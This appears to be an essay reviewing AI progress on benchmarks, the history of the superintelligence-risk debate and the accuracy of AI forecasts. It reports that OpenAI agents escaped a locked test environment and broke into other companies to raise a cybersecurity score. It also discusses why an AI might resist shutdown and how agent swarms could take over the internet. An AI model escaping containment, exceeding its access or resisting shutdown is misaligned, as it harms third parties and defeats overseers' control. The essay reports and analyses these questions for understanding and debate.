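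In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had pressed for the adapted set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model scored poorly. The standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, because every model works under the same conditions. The adapted one is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

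ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapted set-up, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This contradicted the expectation of Chollet's colleagues that AI would need many more moves than people even when it won. It is also strong evidence against the idea that such systems only repeat what they have memorised. However, the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

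Chollet's objection was specific enough for opponents to answer it with a score, and the foundation published the results that went against its own expectations, though critics can complain that his team replaces each test once AI passes it. Those results were more convincing because Chollet had built ARC-AGI to expose a weakness he believed AI had, whereas ImageNet's organisers had no stake in which method won.

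### Symbols, the physical world and experience

Marcus had also argued for years that neural networks would need to build and manipulate symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra tracked the games in a compact, code-like notation of its own. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and the discovery "extraordinarily" vindicating, but added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it worked or how robust the ability was.

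He is partly right. Astra supports the claim that good reasoning uses symbols, but its notation is no evidence that engineers must build in symbolic machinery by hand, because the model came up with the notation during play. Hand-built symbolic programs are still much weaker on their own. Case and Danger describe one in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that scored 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. It was extremely cheap to run, and did better when they combined it with a neural network.

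LeCun doubted language models for other reasons. In talks in 2023 he argued that a system that writes one word at a time will drift into error. If each word has a probability e of ruining the answer, an answer of n words is sound with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer is sound 37 per cent of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if a system cannot recover from a mistake. Current systems check and revise their work, which is how they can produce long proofs.

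LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out most of what a child learns from seeing and moving through the world. Many researchers share this concern. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on embodiment, 75 per cent thought it important for the future of AI research. Success at mathematics and two-dimensional puzzle games is only weak evidence against this argument.

Sutton disappointed many admirers of "The Bitter Lesson" when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were the wrong route. He objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Reinforcement learning now lets models do some of that learning during training. After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed, but it can still learn by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder,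 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules and save confirmed rules and failed guesses in files. They scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It is not yet known whether notes can replace deeper learning over months of real work.

### What counts as scaling

Laboratories no longer rely only on training models to predict the next word. They also reward correct answers through reinforcement learning and give models more computation to reason with before they answer. Critics see these additions as an admission that scaling was not enough. Defenders reply that both are general methods that improve with more computation, the kind "The Bitter Lesson" recommended.

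Much of this disagreement is about what the scaling hypothesis was. Branwen wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was "not the whole picture, but a big part", and expected large text-trained networks to become components of other systems. Reinforcement learning fits easily with that version. Marcus was arguing against "pure scaling", the idea that existing methods needed only more scale, and he has a better case there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Frieder's agents scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard using a compressed model that originally had 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. Parameter count alone clearly does not explain the progress since 2020, though newer models also train on far more data.

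The effect of run-time reasoning is just as hard to isolate. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 35.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning setting at "none" and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. In the adapted set-up, it scored 96.7 per cent even at "none", so preserving its earlier work mattered more than additional reasoning, at least in these games.

A laboratory could test pure scaling directly by training a model only to predict text, using as much computation as a current system receives in all its training, and then comparing the two. The experiment would be very expensive, and the resulting model would probably be hard to sell.

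## How the danger of superintelligent AI became a research subject

Some people have argued that AI that exceeds human ability could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, however people build it. This claim is separate from the dispute over whether scaling current methods can produce such AI. For decades, most of those who pressed it worked outside academic AI. A panel of leading AI researchers wanted to reassure the public about the danger in 2009, but in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies gave it as a reason to slow down their own work.

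### The argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought someone would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century.

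Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how quickly the improvements get harder. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design its successor. If each later step takes half as long as the one before, any number of steps takes less than two years in total. If each step instead takes one and a half times as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the tenth step alone takes 38 years.

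Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a degree, was an outsider by credential and institution. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), argued that an AI's psychology would differ from a person's, so its designers would have to work out how to make it benevolent. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, later combined this concern with Good's explosion. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and so an outsider by discipline, gave the fullest version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In outline, it has five premises:

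1. People can build machines that far surpass them in practically every intellectual field, and eventually they probably will.
2. Such machines could improve their own design, perhaps too fast for people to react.
3. A machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Almost any final goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep that goal and acquire resources (instrumental convergence).
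5. Nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the goals people want, and a machine much cleverer than its makers could stop them from correcting a mistake.

If all five are true, the first superintelligent machine could easily do irreversible harm, and people need to learn how to control it before it exists. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being malicious or arriving soon. Two of its supporters wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that if the machine destroyed humanity, it would do so as a side effect of pursuing something else. Both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but they wanted to start the safety work early because they thought it would take several decades.

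LeCun rejected instrumental convergence. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) quotes him as saying that evolution gave people their desire for control and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. The usual reply is that nobody has to build it in, because even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, which would stop it from fetching the coffee. LeCun thought engineers would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to make a robot that resisted.

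The coffee example shows what a machine would do if it pursued one goal with complete consistency, but not whether training produces such machines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that pessimists had a hidden assumption that AI would be "monomaniacally" focused on a single narrow goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that this view was "a carefully argued conclusion". Researchers can now look for single-minded behaviour in real models, which they could hardly do in 2014.

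### The profession's first answer

AI researchers responded as a group to fears about superintelligent AI before Bostrom's book appeared. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich. One of the panel's three groups examined the fears of "lay people" about losing control of AI.

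*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to shorter-term problems. But the panellists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

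This was mild boundary-work. Horvitz and Selman attributed the radical views to the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers, although Good was a distinguished statistician, and Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener had also warned about losing control of machines. Horvitz and Selman gave hardly any reasons for thinking the danger unlikely. The closest they came was saying that AI had progressed gradually and, by its own researchers' account, rather disappointingly. In 2009 that was a good reason to doubt some futurists' claim that superintelligence was close, but it had little bearing on what would happen if superintelligence arrived later.

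The panel helped make the subject respectable. Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that a new long-running study of AI's effects on society grew out of the panel. Three former panellists and one co-author later wrote *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which held that AI's short-term and long-term implications were both critically important.

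### The open letter and overpopulation on Mars

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Horvitz and Stuart Russell were among the thousands who signed it. The letter contained no forecast of extinction, so researchers who doubted the intelligence explosion could sign it too. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants the same month.

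Two months later Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes Russell's reply that the comparison was false because people were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

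The computer scientist Michael Littman had a better argument for waiting. He accepted that raising awareness might be useful, but thought that designing specific safeguards before anyone understood general AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ng's joke depends on the danger being remote, but Littman's objection would hold even if it were fairly close, as long as nobody knew what the dangerous system would look like. The fact that safety researchers had already published papers doesn't show that their results will apply to the machines people eventually build.

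### The Etzioni poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire in 2016 that existential risk was "just way overblown". In March of that year, he had surveyed AAAI fellows, who are researchers honoured for long records of achievement. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 fellows answered.

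| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within ten years | None |
| Between ten and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

In MIT Technology Review, Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known researchers who did consider it a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

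Etzioni's poll was good evidence that senior researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell were right about what it measured, but they were less careful with their own evidence, an earlier survey in which Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

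Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He apologised for that, and Bostrom accepted. In 2020 Etzioni made a more useful contribution by listing signs that ought to worry people, which told his opponents what would change his mind. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the list, which included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that pass limited language tests such as Winograd schemas. Winograd schemas are sentences that a reader needs common sense to interpret, like Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, and language models now handle them easily.

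### Who counted as an expert

Critics often said that leading safety researchers wrote no code and so could not judge the risk. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected this complaint along with many insults, including "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "crypto-religious". He replied that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. He also argued that most AI researchers are experts in some branch such as computer vision, which does not make them experts in safety, just as an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits.

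This was boundary-work too, and Yampolskiy did not apply it consistently. He discounted web developers and psychologists because they had no formal training, but Yudkowsky had none either. He wrote that a majority of AI researchers could not settle the matter, because 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. Yet he defined AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the "scientific consensus". People who are already worried are more likely to take up safety research, so agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence. Yampolskiy conceded that the evidence about future superintelligence was thinner than the evidence about existing systems, and that "skepticism" was a fair word for doubts about it.

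Each side's argument about credentials has some bearing on whom to trust about particular premises, but neither can show whether the danger is real. People who build AI probably know more than philosophers about how hard the next improvement will be, but programming skill doesn't help much in deciding whether intelligence and goals can vary independently. Finding out what goals training produces requires experiments, so the complaint about code had some force while safety research was mostly theoretical. It lost that force as researchers began testing real models. Nobody on either side had experience of superintelligence, so no group of experts had a record of being right about it.

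### What changed minds

Endorsements, money and evidence from models arrived at different times, so their effects can be partly separated. Around 2015, researchers could still learn little about the argument from how AI systems behaved. Rapid progress in deep learning made powerful AI seem less remote, but the concern gained standing largely because established people vouched for it. One of them was Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who could not be dismissed as ignorant of AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, himself an outsider, answered one sceptic's list of unworried experts with a list of his own, which included only highly respected researchers.

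Grants such as Musk's, and new centres at universities including Berkeley and Cambridge, let people study the danger of superintelligent AI full time without first persuading most of their colleagues that it was serious. Rosenblatt's successors had lacked this kind of support in the 1970s.

In 2023 some researchers changed their minds because of the models themselves. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about the danger. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital network can share what each has learned, which brains cannot do. Bengio also shortened his estimate sharply, to between five and twenty years. In May both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside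 preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it.

Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks and had little to gain by calling them dangerous, so their change of mind deserves to be taken seriously. But LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same models and did not change his mind. The new evidence was mostly about what the models could do, so it made superintelligence seem closer without showing what goals a superintelligent system would have.

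More direct evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own training. The agents had found harmful means to an ordinary goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described them as sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. This differs from the popular picture of a machine fighting to stay alive, but it fits the theory, which treats survival only as a means to a goal.

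### The calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion. The 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Willison (2026) later put the number at 1,324. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

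In September, Amodei went further and called for AI development to slow down immediately. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Littman had made much the same objection to early safety research, and Amodei now thought it no longer applied. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day.

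In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, but he still opposed a general pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

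Even in 2026, insiders who warned about AI distanced themselves from others who did. In an essay that January, Amodei dismissed the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 as often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, though he also wrote that real danger was now considerably closer. The AAAI panel had used science fiction to set apart people who feared losing control of AI, whereas Amodei shared that fear and used the comparison to distinguish his own version from other people's.

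Acceptance of the danger as a research subject does not confirm the forecast. Physicists have spent decades on a respectable search for proton decay, although nobody has ever observed it. The agents' escape supports parts of the argument about superintelligence, but no machine has yet tested all five premises. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which refuted his date but not his argument. The signatures of laboratory heads cannot prove the argument.

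### Objections that remain

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, which would give societies time to adapt. They reject the idea that AI is a new kind of being that people must either control or obey. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that people can limit an AI's power through audits, monitoring and restricted access even if they cannot perfect its goals. They therefore favour making institutions more resilient over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

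The July break-ins are a problem for this argument's claim about speed, because an agent that hacks a company does not have to wait for the company to adopt it. They are less of a problem for its claim about resilience, because the damage was minimal and better containment is an ordinary engineering task. The disagreement is largely about whether such defences will keep working as the systems get more capable, and one contained incident isn't enough to settle that.

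Other critics object to the priority the subject receives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms AI already causes. It also quotes Dietterich, by then a former AAAI president, who argued that asking researchers to estimate the chance of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. The complaint about attention could be right even if superintelligence is dangerous, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the danger. Some work helps with both problems. Outside auditors, for instance, can check a model for discrimination and for signs that it is evading control.

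The calls of 2026 also revived suspicion about motives. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small laboratories, unlike large ones, could not absorb its fixed costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Musk, who gave his support, also had a financial interest, since Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from him.

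These are good reasons to have people outside the companies write the rules, but weaker reasons to disbelieve the warning. In 2021 Yampolskiy argued that AI companies would deny the danger to protect their income, as tobacco companies had done. Critics now attribute the companies' warnings to the same commercial interest, so that interest alone does not establish whether the danger is real. The sacrifices companies make are better evidence of what they believe. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed some releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, a real but small sacrifice for a company in the lead.

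## Forecasts by researchers, superforecasters and the public

Enough short-term, precise forecasts about AI have passed their dates to compare the people who made them, mainly AI researchers, superforecasters and the public. Nobody can yet score a forecast about superintelligence. Superforecasters have a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but they are usually outsiders to the subjects they forecast, including AI. Their scores therefore help show how much specialist knowledge helps in predicting what AI will do next.

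### Sixty years of predicted dates

Armstrong and colleagues, who examined Dreyfus's case, also looked at AI timelines in general. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had searched the internet for predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after excluding those later than 2100. They did not converge over the decades, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

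More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. If people in 1970 and 2010 both answer "about twenty years", their answers can't contain much information about how far the field has come.

Armstrong and colleagues thought human-level AI was inherently difficult to predict. They drew on work by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when similar problems keep recurring and they soon learn whether they were right. Human-level AI would be a unique event, and forecasters may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguished "grind" from insight. Project managers can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then gone unproven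 for about 150 years.

Experts made one of the worst early forecasts about AI. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop that gave AI its name. They expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. The organisers knew as much about computers as anyone, and their plan was careful and detailed. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the organisers' forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available. It turned out much worse than the forecasts Dreyfus made ten years later with no training in AI.

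### A misread column

The best-known finding from these 95 predictions, that experts' timelines were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was wrong. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reported it, and the 2014 paper repeated it. If it were true, it would be a strong reason to ignore AI researchers' timelines.

Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. To separate experts from non-experts, they had apparently used a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. The entry "expert authority" could mean an expert who gave no reasons or a layman who relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model was counted as a non-expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had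 made a mistake.

The table below sorts the predictions by who made them. The medians are for predictions since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The percentages come from a new analysis by Armstrong that Grace published with the correction.

| Group | Median date | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
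| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts were decades apart, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. AGI researchers and futurists were much more likely than other people to predict AI in about twenty years. AI Impacts suggests that such differences may arise because some groups know more than others, or because people choose their field according to their hopes for it. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the people who work on it will be optimists even if they have no better information.

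### What thousands of researchers expected

Published predictions come only from people who chose to publish them. AI Impacts tries to avoid this selection bias by writing to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the autumn 2023 survey, which 15 per cent of those contacted answered, or 2,778 people.

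Scientific American claimed in a headline that the survey exaggerated apocalyptic risks, which could happen if, for example, worried researchers were keener to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk. She adds that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group. This is a good defence of the sample, but it does not show that the respondents can forecast, and Grace herself calls their answers rough estimates.

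The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047. This differs from the date a typical respondent would give. If three people put the chance by 2047 at 90, 40 and 20 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, but two of the three think a later date more likely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

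The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The LessWrong post *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* sets the answers to the two questions side by side:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

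In 2023 these dates were 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. One possible reason is that people who received the occupations question had first considered lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought more obstacles to mind.

The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents who had to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to name a probability for each year implied 34 years. Because wording can double the estimate, the exact date deserves little trust.

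Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether experts' earlier dates reflect learning or the habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The surveys suggest learning, at least up to 2023, because habit would have kept the predicted wait constant, and it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

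Respondents learned unevenly, however. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Respondents expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. Even so, respondents do not seem to have worked out the distant date from the nearer ones.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

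The 2023 survey asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Respondents gave it an even chance of happening by about 2050, 27 years away. They expected AI to produce theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals in 22 years. AI Impacts' next survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for solving a long-standing problem, which is the date Todd cites. OpenAI announced its solution to the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow in September 2026, 21 months after that survey and about 28 years before the median date.

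The researchers had reasons for caution in 2024. AI did not reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, until July 2025, 14 months before OpenAI's announcement. Many people shared Todd's suspicion that AI would find it much harder to come up with new ideas than to give known answers. People who publish at machine-learning conferences are rarely research mathematicians, so they were partly guessing about another discipline.

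A median date does not show how badly someone forecast, because it leaves out how much probability they gave to an early success. In 2025, experts on a forecasting panel put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. One such surprise would be weak evidence of bad forecasting. The experts' errors are more worrying because so many forecasts of AI's abilities missed in the same direction.

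### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast the answers to 172 questions alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the answers were known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

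| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were surprised, and the superforecasters even more so. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change usually makes forecasts on such questions more accurate, and this habit probably explains part of the superforecasters' record. AI was an unusual case in which the same habit made their forecasts less accurate.

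The climate questions suggest that specialists may have done better on AI because they were optimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists in both fields were therefore more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. AI specialists may have known something that superforecasters didn't, but optimism about the technology they study would have produced the same results.

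Educated members of the public did far worse than either group. Their typical score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change, each did at least as well as individual superforecasters and specialists.

The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on any of the long-term risks to humanity. These results do not show that people who fear extinction from AI are better or worse forecasters than people who dismiss it. But 38 questions with answers within three years are a weak test of anyone's judgement about the year 2100.

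According to the forum post *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of specialists' dates for advanced AI grew by 35 per cent during the tournament, despite discussion, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 38 per cent. The superforecasters' AI results show that their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. On one question that is still open, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9 per cent.

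### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began asking a standing panel for new forecasts every month. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

The first three rounds of forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) did not support the common assumption that economists doubt AI and industry staff believe in it. Expert groups differed significantly in 32 of 408 question-by-question comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. But individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at most a 30 per cent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it at least 81 per cent. The paper attributes about half the variation in the forecasts to such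 disagreement and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 per cent of questions. The experts expected far less than the leaders of AI companies, some of whom were predicting superhuman AI within a few years.

The institute misreported one of these early results. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose each one as closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23 per cent for this scenario, and the institute presented the answer as a 23 per cent chance that it would happen. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 45 per cent of the vote in a two-way race may think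 the candidate has almost no chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording, but the answers do not show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on every question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held in April and May, which included a question about AI's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The evaluation organisation METR measures time horizons for software tasks.

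| Forecast (medians) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI completes 8-hour tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

When the round opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two groups' medians.

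Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts had. The panel rates AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. People who know less about a subject may start further from the truth but correct themselves faster, which a single comparison of the groups will miss.

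Neither the experts nor the superforecasters expected AGI very soon. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

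### Scoring the eighteen months to October 2026

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the preceding 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. He thought anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

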